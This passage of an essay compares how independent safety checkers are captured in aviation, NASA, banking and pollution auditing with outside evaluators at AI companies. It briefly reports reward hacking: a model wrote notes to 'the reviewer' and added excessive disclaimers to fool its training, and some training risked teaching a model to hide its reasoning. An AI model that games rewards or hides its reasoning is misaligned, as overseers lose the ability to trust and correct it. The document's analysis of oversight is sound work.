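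Two years is also a short time, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they called these numbers far from definitive. The regulator was persuaded enough to reform its audits in 2015 with guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

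A second laboratory can check a soot reading by visiting the same chimney a week later and measuring again. A second AI evaluator can likewise repeat a test and find a wrong score. Capture would be hardest to detect in judgements about what the score means, such as whether a novice could make a weapon, because evaluators may honestly disagree about them.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

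The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them. But the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers.

This arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers who were acting for the FAA. It also found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

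The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, cited Boeing's 2016 survey of employees with delegated powers. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected, which suggests that the company's influence reached people it did not pay.

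A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary took a more favourable view in January 2020, judging the certification system effective and supporting continued delegation. Both views can be right if delegation usually works, since engineers can feel pressure without giving in to it. The survey does not show that pressure changed the approval of MCAS. The FAA's lack of information is a better-supported explanation for the approval, and it would have mattered even if every delegated engineer had resisted pressure from Boeing.

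### Staff accounts of pressure at AI companies

Safety staff inside an AI company depend on it for their salaries, promotions and access to the model, and many also own shares in it. Any of these ties could lead to capture. Most of the public evidence on whether this happens comes from current and former staff, who may be unusually unhappy or well informed.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date. Staff said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

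The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers now had days for work that had once taken months. One person who had tested the earlier GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it was confident in its methods. That answer is reasonable for tests that a computer can run overnight, but less convincing for abilities that people find only by using a model for weeks.

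Evaluators can be rushed without being captured. If they write that they had six days and could not rule out a danger, they have kept their independence, and the executive knows how far to rely on the result. They would start to be captured if they felt obliged to express the same confidence as they would after six weeks. Neither newspaper's account settles whether that happened.

*Organization Matters*, a 2025 interview study of people who red-team generative AI, reports that resistance and inertia in their organisations limited what red teaming could achieve. This is more a failure to listen than capture, because red teamers whose findings are ignored still have independent opinions. It could become capture if they learned to report only the findings that managers wanted. Interviews can uncover such problems, but they don't reliably show how common they are.

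### Evidence that safety staff can still say no

AI companies have delayed profitable work because of their safety staff's concerns, which suggests that those staff are not thoroughly captured. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, and Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month.

In February 2026, Anthropic also discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model was learning to fool its training process. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the tasks.

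After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. During its security drive in the spring, it had also stopped work on most new product features and set conditions each team had to meet before returning to its old work.

These decisions had drawbacks for the company, but several also helped it commercially. A model that fakes success is a worse product, and better security protects the company's most valuable property. A harder test would be a danger that threatens only outsiders and that the company gains nothing by fixing. Because executives made or approved them, the decisions are also better evidence of the executives' caution than of how freely a junior evaluator can disagree.

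Anthropic's admissions are somewhat better evidence. It disclosed that some training runs had accidentally used the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It also disclosed the warnings that its reviewers wrongly dismissed. A company that cared only about its image could have left both out. But the account comes from Anthropic alone, and readers cannot know what it omitted.

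Anthropic could use the dismissed warnings to run a small version of the Gujarat test. It could send warnings at random either to reviewers who answer to the team that owns the training task or to reviewers who don't, then have specialists decide which warnings were correct. If the first group wrongly dismissed 20% of the correct warnings and the second group 10%, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 200 correct warnings in each group. It could not run the same experiment on decisions to release a model, where capture could do the most harm, because it makes too few of them.

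## Outside evaluators at AI companies: what they can see, say and stop

Outside evaluators don't rely on an AI company for salary or shares, but they need its permission to see almost anything. Until recently, companies mostly let them test a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out that a company's own staff may use a dangerous model long before the public does. Many risks also depend as much on how the company monitors a model as on the model itself. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's research environment, so a test of the finished product could not have caught it.

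In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same. Both companies call such evaluators "embedded", meaning they work inside the company but another organisation employs them. In the National Research Council's 1993 report, embedded checkers instead answered to the developers' own managers.

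### METR's team at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-level access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood with Employee-Level Access*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the reported terms, METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

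METR's next large report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Under looser rules than before, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The work had begun in August, before Anthropic announced its narrower redaction rules, which may explain why this report followed looser ones.

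The redactions matter because the evidence was hard to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the main benchmark gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Readers might prefer a different figure if they could see all the evidence, but they have to trust how METR weighed the parts Anthropic removed. That is still better than having to trust Anthropic, since METR has less reason to make the company look good.

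In March, METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that publishing the redacted passages would have hurt Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk. It also noted that one passage withheld as intellectual property contained no intellectual property.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the text. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A thoroughly captured evaluator would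 be unlikely to publish either finding. However, the November review came almost four months after the date it assessed, which is a long time for a warning about the speed of AI research.

METR is funded by donations and says it has never accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it uses large numbers of free tokens from these companies, which are the units they use to measure model use. This is a weaker tie than a fee, although a company could withdraw the tokens and access to its models at the same time.

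In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also says that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR's public disagreements weaken the complaint about its ties to companies but don't remove it. METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledged that its working relationships with companies had affected some judgement calls.

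The complaint that outside evaluators have too few staff is stronger. METR's study of research speed took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person, while Intermetrics still had 24 people checking the shuttle's software when NASA wanted to end its contract. The complaint that outside evaluators lack authority is correct.

### Accenture, which Anthropic pays

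Anthropic's other large arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture, which will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Many details are still undecided, including what evaluators should see and how they should report what they find.

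Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the two companies have other business to protect.

In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people who run its evaluation business may feel less secure, because that business could depend heavily on one customer. As in Gujarat before the experiment, the client chooses and pays the checker.

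### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject.

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect their reasoning about it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a test of its monitors planned |
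| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. The assessors may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and talk to staff, but only as far as each subject requires. METR sets its own priorities within its chosen training run.

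Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after verifying it independently or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours out of reports, and engineers may speak more freely knowing that a casual remark won't be published. It also gives the company control over facts that staff know but nobody wrote down. One such fact at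 OpenAI in July was who had known about the agents' message board.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners but has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Goodfire, whose role Mowshowitz compares to contract work, is the least independent of the four because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That may make it more useful to the people training the models, who can act on a finding the same week.

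### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release, and companies take part voluntarily. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors both early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended and says each team applies its own methods.

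Anthropic says a jailbreak found by the two government institutes led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. The institutes had tested several versions of the system, including some without safeguards. But neither institute can order a company to fix anything, so such results depend on the company being willing to learn about problems and fix them.

The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which has legal powers. In June 2026, the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A bad test result could in principle lead to another order like this, though the power to issue it comes from export law, not from the testing agreements.

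### Access and powers compared

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | METR | Details still open | Each assessor and OpenAI agree a scope | The institutes, for models the company shares |
| Who pays? | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors for METR; unclear for the others | Taxpayers |
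| What can they see? | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Access comparable to an employee's is the aim | What each scope requires | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards |
| Who can redact or delay? | Anthropic can redact in set categories | No standard yet | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays | The institutes publish selectively and protect company secrets |
| Can a finding stop a release? | No | No | No | Not by itself |
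| Nearest 1993 form | Classical | Modified | Modified, with Goodfire closer to embedded | Classical |

The last row is a judgement, and METR fits the role of a classical checker only loosely. It has its own money, managers and methods, as a classical checker should. But classical checkers worked for the customer, and the Navy could refuse software that its second laboratory had found unsafe. METR has no customer with that power. If Anthropic rejects a finding, METR can publish its objection and hope that customers, lawmakers or Anthropic's own board will act.

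Like Intermetrics, OpenAI's assessors need approval for much of what they examine. But they can tell the public what they were not allowed to examine, a right that would have helped Intermetrics.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners have more legal power. American law lets them inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and makes it a crime to obstruct them. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. METR sees what Anthropic agreed to show it and can't compel anyone to answer.

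METR is freer than bank examiners to publish what it finds. Examiners' findings about a particular bank are mostly confidential by law, so the public rarely learns of a disagreement unless it ends in a formal order. METR relies on publicity in place of legal power, so redactions hurt it more than they would hurt a regulator.

Research on bank supervision suggests that keeping examiners close has both benefits and risks. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied banks after their regulator closed a local field office. These banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. Distant examiners therefore seem to restrain banks less.

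David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University who reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision in 2009, found its staff too deferential to the banks. One person told him they saw regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. These accounts came from insiders after a financial crisis, when people were looking for someone to blame, and they can't show how common the problem was.

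*Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, provides firmer evidence that an examiner's employer matters. State and federal examiners took turns inspecting the same American banks on a fixed schedule, and the federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. Since the banks were the same, the difference must come mostly from the examiners, though the tougher ones may not always have been right.

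Bank regulators try to keep examiners from growing too close to the banks they oversee by rotating lead examiners, typically after about five years. A 2004 law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. There is less evidence that rotation works than that closeness is a problem. Rotation did not stop the false reports in Gujarat, where the plants chose each new auditor. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These could matter a great deal because evaluators and AI companies recruit the same few specialists, who may change jobs twice within six months.

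### Closing gaps or adding another interface

An outsider who can talk to every team might notice a pattern that no single team has seen. At OpenAI, such a person might have connected the warnings from May and June before the attack on Hugging Face. An outsider visiting for six weeks to study alignment tests would probably not have come across those warnings.

The best evidence that outsiders find what insiders miss comes from short attacks on monitoring systems. METR's *Updates* records that in March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. Unlike employees of either company, METR can also share lessons from one with the other, within the limits of confidentiality.

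But each outside evaluator also adds a handoff. A warning first raised in conversation has to get through OpenAI's confirmation rule and then redaction, and the public may see it only after a delay. The outside organisation also has to keep sensitive information secure. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key to public models from METR and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

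Dividing the work among several assessors can leave areas that none of them covers, even if all four do excellent work. Suppose a company has 20 areas that need an outside check and each of four assessors takes five. If they coordinate perfectly, they cover everything. If each chooses at random, the expected number of areas that nobody examines is

20 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 6

OpenAI and its assessors chose four closely related assignments, all about how models behave and whether anyone would notice. None covers test environments run by contractors such as Irregular, where an open connection went unnoticed for months, or who at OpenAI may restart a test after an incident. Other staff may be dealing with both subjects, but outsiders could find out only if they asked for a wider scope and OpenAI agreed.

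Having many outside evaluators isn't enough by itself, as banking shows. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank and that regulators had placed none of them in that office. The examiners had the legal right to go there but had concentrated on the departments that seemed riskiest.

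METR's broader remit at Anthropic should make such gaps less likely, since its staff can follow a problem from one team to the next. But six people can't examine most of the company. METR also works at both companies, receives money from the UK institute and advises the European Union's AI Office. If METR has a blind spot, the same danger could go unnoticed at several organizations that look independent of one another.

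### What the law requires and what Amodei proposes

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing. They may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help increase the supply.

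The Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it, restrict the model's sale, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore stop a release in one large market. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, which is when most of the incidents of 2026 happened.

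California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in their report on each new model how involved those evaluators were. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

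In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed requiring leading AI companies to assess their risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training. Unlike with METR's arrangements, a company could not end the evaluations when they became inconvenient, and somebody with legal authority could act on a finding.

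David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would write rules to suit themselves. A company that can spend $1 billion on evaluation could comply with such rules more easily than a new competitor. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting small firms, as California did when it applied its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An exemption would not help a mid-sized company just above the threshold.

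It is also unclear what the evaluators would check a company against. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't make standardised claims that someone could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the science. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which has discussed becoming an evaluator for Anthropic, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026).

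Cotra's objection is a stronger argument against letting evaluators decide whether a model is safe than against giving them access. Evaluators can check whether a test network has an open connection, or whether a company kept its promise to monitor every run, without a theory of misaligned AI. Governments could require those checks now, while evaluators publish their reasoning on the harder questions so that other researchers can dispute it.

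## How much independence is enough

METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic, but it can't stop the company from releasing a model. After the Columbia accident, investigators concluded that NASA needed engineers with more power than METR has. They would work inside the agency but outside the shuttle program, and could refuse to let a shuttle fly with a known problem. NASA tried this but changed the arrangement within about a year, and its safety advisers were still raising concerns about the result in 2026.

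### The Columbia Board's argument

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued roughly as follows:

1. Program managers have to weigh safety against cost and schedule.
2. People who have to weigh these things will waive safety requirements too readily.
3. So the requirements, and the power to waive them, should belong to engineers with a separate budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

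Managers have to watch the budget and schedule, but the Board objected that NASA had also given the shuttle program control of its own safety work, technical requirements and waivers. A manager who was running late could therefore relax the rule that was causing the delay.

As evidence that such managers waive too much, the Board pointed to the shuttle's list of critical parts. For 4,222 entries, a failure would destroy the orbiter and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, or 77%. But NASA gave a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part, so the total reflects the shuttle's design as much as its managers' judgement. More troubling, over 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The National Research Council's auditors had also complained in 1988 that the written justifications seemed biased towards proving the design safe.

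A simple calculation shows when the claim holds. Delaying a launch is worthwhile if the chance of disaster that the delay would remove is greater than

cost of delay / cost of disaster

If a delay costs $10 million and a disaster costs $2 billion, roughly the price of the shuttle Endeavour, the threshold for delaying a launch is a 0.5% risk of disaster. If a manager feels the whole cost of the delay but only a tenth of the cost of the disaster, perhaps because a disaster seems remote, the manager's threshold rises to 5%. Even acting in good faith, this manager will approve launches with risks between 0.5% and 5%.

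The Board's remedy has a problem under the same calculation. Engineers with no responsibility for the schedule lose nothing from a delay, so their threshold is zero and they have no reason to accept any risk. Spaceflight always involves some risk, so someone who answers for both safety and schedule still has to settle disputes between the two sides.

### Three recommendations and a third key

The Board made three recommendations about NASA's organisation. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

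| Recommendation | What NASA should do | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| R7.5-1 | Create an independent Technical Engineering Authority, with money from headquarters, to own the technical requirements and all waivers | Managers excusing themselves from their own rules |
| R7.5-2 | Give the headquarters safety office direct authority over the shuttle's whole safety organisation, and its own resources | Capture |
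| R7.5-3 | Reorganise the integration office so that it covers every part of the shuttle, including the orbiter | Handoff gaps |

R7.5-1 gives the technical authority at least eight duties. Some are decisions, such as granting waivers, ruling on what counts as an anomaly and verifying that a shuttle is ready to launch. Others are engineering work, such as following trends and analysing hazards across the whole vehicle. The authority needs to do this engineering work itself, because if it relied on the program's analysis it would seldom have grounds to refuse a waiver.

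The Board did not prescribe a detailed organisation. It required NASA to have a detailed plan for these reforms before flying again, but not to finish them, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003).

A task force working with the research organisation RAND had made a simpler proposal in 2002. NASA and its main contractor each certified that a shuttle was ready to fly, and the task force wanted an independent safety body to hold a third "key", so that no launch could go ahead without its agreement. The Board thought this imperfect, but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down launch preparations. It also wanted that body to be able to intervene after launch, which a launch key would not allow. On Columbia's last flight, for example, the chance to order pictures came only once the shuttle was in orbit.

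Every extra key also delays some safe launches. If each holder wrongly refuses 5% of safe launches, independently of the others, two keys delay about 10% of them and three keys delay 14%. In return, a third holder who recognised half the dangers that the first two missed would halve the number of dangerous launches. A holder with no analysis of their own would recognise few of those dangers but cause nearly as much delay.

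### Submarines and naval reactors

The Board compared NASA with three organisations that had good safety records. The first was SUBSAFE, a submarine safety program the US Navy started two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Its program managers cannot relax a safety requirement without approval from both the organisation that owns the requirement and a separate one that verifies compliance. The Navy grants few waivers, and budget pressure has relatively little effect on SUBSAFE. A second submarine, Scorpion, sank in 1968, but it had not completed its SUBSAFE certification.

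The Navy and the Department of Energy jointly run Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion from research to disposal. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to have to deal with the results of a bad decision. The program records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to change one can find out why it was set.

At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the requirements are responsible for safety, not only a separate office that watches them. One advantage is that an engineer who set the temperature limit for a pipe, for example, knows what the limit protects and how much margin it contains. NASA's safety staff, in the Board's view, had to either rubber-stamp the program's analysis or argue in a committee against people who nearly always knew more.

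Ownership also shifts the burden of proof. An overseer who objects to a launch has to show that something is dangerous, whereas a manager who needs a waiver has to persuade the requirement's owner that going ahead is safe. If the evidence is poor, the requirement stands. When Columbia's engineers asked for pictures, they had to show that the situation was unsafe.

Owners can set requirements badly, and an engineer who set a limit too loosely may be less likely than others to notice. SUBSAFE's separate verifiers offer some protection, but they mainly check whether people have met a requirement, so a badly chosen limit could still pass.

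By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Dividing three by that number gives a 95% upper limit on the accident rate of about one per 1,800 reactor-years. Although this is strong evidence that the reactors were safe, it is weak evidence that the Navy's organisational structure was the reason. The Board chose these organisations for their success and did not look for others with the same structure that had failed. The Navy had also run many similar reactors for decades, so its engineers had far more experience to draw on than NASA's, who had only a few shuttles.

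### The 2.9% and 14.6% failure rates

The Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that supports the US Air Force. Its staff follow a rocket from the first design requirements to the analysis after its flight, and they have their own laboratories. Before launch, it sends the Air Force a formal letter confirming that it has independently verified that the rocket is ready. The Board credited this work with reducing engineering errors. It reported a 2.9% failure rate for the expendable rockets the corporation reviewed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector.

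The figures came from a September 2002 briefing at one of the Aerospace Corporation's own forums, and the Board did not report how many launches they covered. One failure in 34 launches and six in 41 would give the same percentages. With numbers that small, a gap at least this large in Aerospace's favour would appear about 9% of the time even if both groups were equally reliable. With twice as many launches and failures in each group, it would appear about 1% of the time.

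The two groups also had different rockets and customers. The Air Force mostly launched expensive satellites on established rockets, while some commercial companies were introducing new ones, which fail more often. If established rockets failed 3% of the time and new ones 30%, regardless of who checked them, new rockets would have to make up 43% of commercial launches to produce the commercial failure rate of 14.6%. That is a large share, so the choice of rocket probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain much of it. Military customers may also have paid for more testing of every kind.

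It would be fairer to compare launches of the same rocket with and without Aerospace's checks. This was possible in principle, because the Air Force and commercial customers both used Atlas and Delta rockets. The Board's figures are compatible with a large benefit from independent checking, but they don't measure it. The Air Force also lost three Titan IV missions in a row in 1998 and 1999, despite Aerospace's checks.

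### What distance costs

Air Force officials told the National Research Council's committee on shuttle software that independent checkers found errors others would have overlooked. The officials also thought developers did better work when they knew a capable team would examine it. But the further the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. If developers add two features a week that rely on a faulty one and learn of the fault after two months, they have about 17 features to recheck.

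Checkers who work at a distance from the developers also lose familiarity with the system. NASA's engineers were independent of Boeing during Starliner's development, but they did not know the capsule well enough to certify it with confidence.

NASA's safety engineers had become distant from its own designers too. System safety engineering looks for ways a whole system could cause harm. The Columbia Board found that NASA had separated this work from mainstream engineering and hidden it among the other safety specialities at headquarters, and that it was too weak to influence design (finding F7.4-4).

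Nancy Leveson, who had chaired the council's software committee, thought the reforms after Challenger were partly to blame. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, which she wrote with Cutcher-Gershenfeld, criticises NASA for placing its new safety group in the quality organisation rather than in engineering. Quality staff often had low prestige among engineers, so the move reduced the group's influence on designs. At times one system safety engineer supported an entire NASA center. The paper draws partly on conversations with current and former NASA safety engineers, who had reason to want more prestige for their field, but the Board's finding supports the paper's criticism.

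Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld conclude that system safety needs independence from project management "(but not engineering)". Independence and closeness therefore conflict much less than they seem to. A safety engineer can work beside the designers every day if the program manager doesn't control the engineer's budget, career or right to object. But friendship with the designers can still influence a safety engineer who is funded from outside the project.

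### NASA's technical authority

After the Columbia accident, NASA admitted that its safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence". It set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, where specialists from across the agency could study urgent technical problems. In September 2003, Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House science committee, complained that NASA was advertising safety changes that did not seem to address the accident board's findings. In 2004, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld found that the new center had no procedures yet for reviewing the safety of every program and, to their surprise, no system safety engineering.

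The independent technical authority came closer to what the Board wanted. By 2005, NASA's chief engineer was giving "warrants" to experts, each responsible for one system, such as the orbiter, or for one engineering discipline across the agency. Warrant holders set technical requirements and ruled on waivers. They did not report to program managers, and headquarters funded their work. On questions of human safety, they had the same authority as a program manager, and either side could take a dispute to headquarters.

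NASA asked Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to examine what could go wrong with the authority. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) identified four general risks in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. The authority might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had too little effect on the design. They derived 250 specific risks from these four. An authority that is too cautious or too slow also loses support, so programs will look for ways around it.

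Dulac and colleagues also simulated NASA's human spaceflight program and found that a successful technical authority could greatly reduce risk. But they modeled success as better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for the people making safety decisions. If the model is right, the result shows that these changes would help, but not that NASA would achieve them. In another simulation, giving more work to contractors made little difference until NASA could no longer integrate and oversee it, and then risk rose sharply. The researchers concluded from their simplest model that executives should examine safety most carefully when a program seems most successful.

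Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, soon replaced the warrant holders. From 2006, NASA gave technical authority to the existing engineering departments at its centers, which reported to the center directors rather than to the programs. Griffin wanted three separate certifications before a flight. The technical authority certified that the requirements were enough for safety, the program manager certified that the program had met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied. The three certifiers depended less on one another than they would have if all had been approving the same thing, because each had a different question to answer and could not assume that someone else had already answered it.

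NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* present the revised system as carrying out R7.5-1 and extend it to all space flight programs. But NASA's *Technical Authority Process* says program managers are still ultimately responsible for safety. This avoids the danger that managers will leave safety to somebody else, though it also keeps much of the responsibility with people under pressure to launch.

The change was perhaps an improvement on the Board's plan in one respect, because engineering departments know the hardware, as Naval Reactors' engineers do, and the arrangement fits Leveson's rule. But it was also a retreat, because the same departments do work for the projects. An engineer may have to rule on a requirement that a colleague is struggling to meet, and separate funding does not remove that kind of pressure.

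### The appeal over STS-121

The new arrangement was tested in 2006, when program managers wanted to launch the shuttle mission STS-121 but the engineering and safety authorities were worried about foam coming off another part of the fuel tank. The authorities appealed, and the dispute reached Griffin because nobody below him could settle it. In NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013), Griffin says such a decision deserved the attention of NASA's top management and the process had worked well.

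Griffin chose to launch, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait at the space station for rescue. The shuttle landed safely, but that proves little about the decision, as NASA should have learned from its earlier foam strikes. Still, the process was better than in 2003, because the objection reached Griffin before the launch and he had to overrule it openly. But the authorities could only appeal, whereas the third key would have let them stop the launch.

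The shuttle's later record can't show whether the reforms made it safer. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia and lost none. It had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been

(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68

### Fewer engineers to use the authority

Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, warned that new structures alone would probably not last. The protections that NASA created after Challenger had slowly decayed under the same pressures that made them necessary. The technical authority still exists, at least on paper. NASA's governance handbook (2023) records that the agency updated its formal dissent process in 2020 and clarified technical authority in 2023.

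In its 2025 annual report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel nevertheless listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges, according to NASA. The panel wanted assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

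Resources may be the hardest of these to secure. GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports that NASA cut its workforce by over 20% in 2025 and that the cuts were affecting many projects. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that they will leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960. An authority that loses its experts can still refuse a waiver, but it may no longer have the knowledge to judge when it should.

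### Decisions to separate from the program

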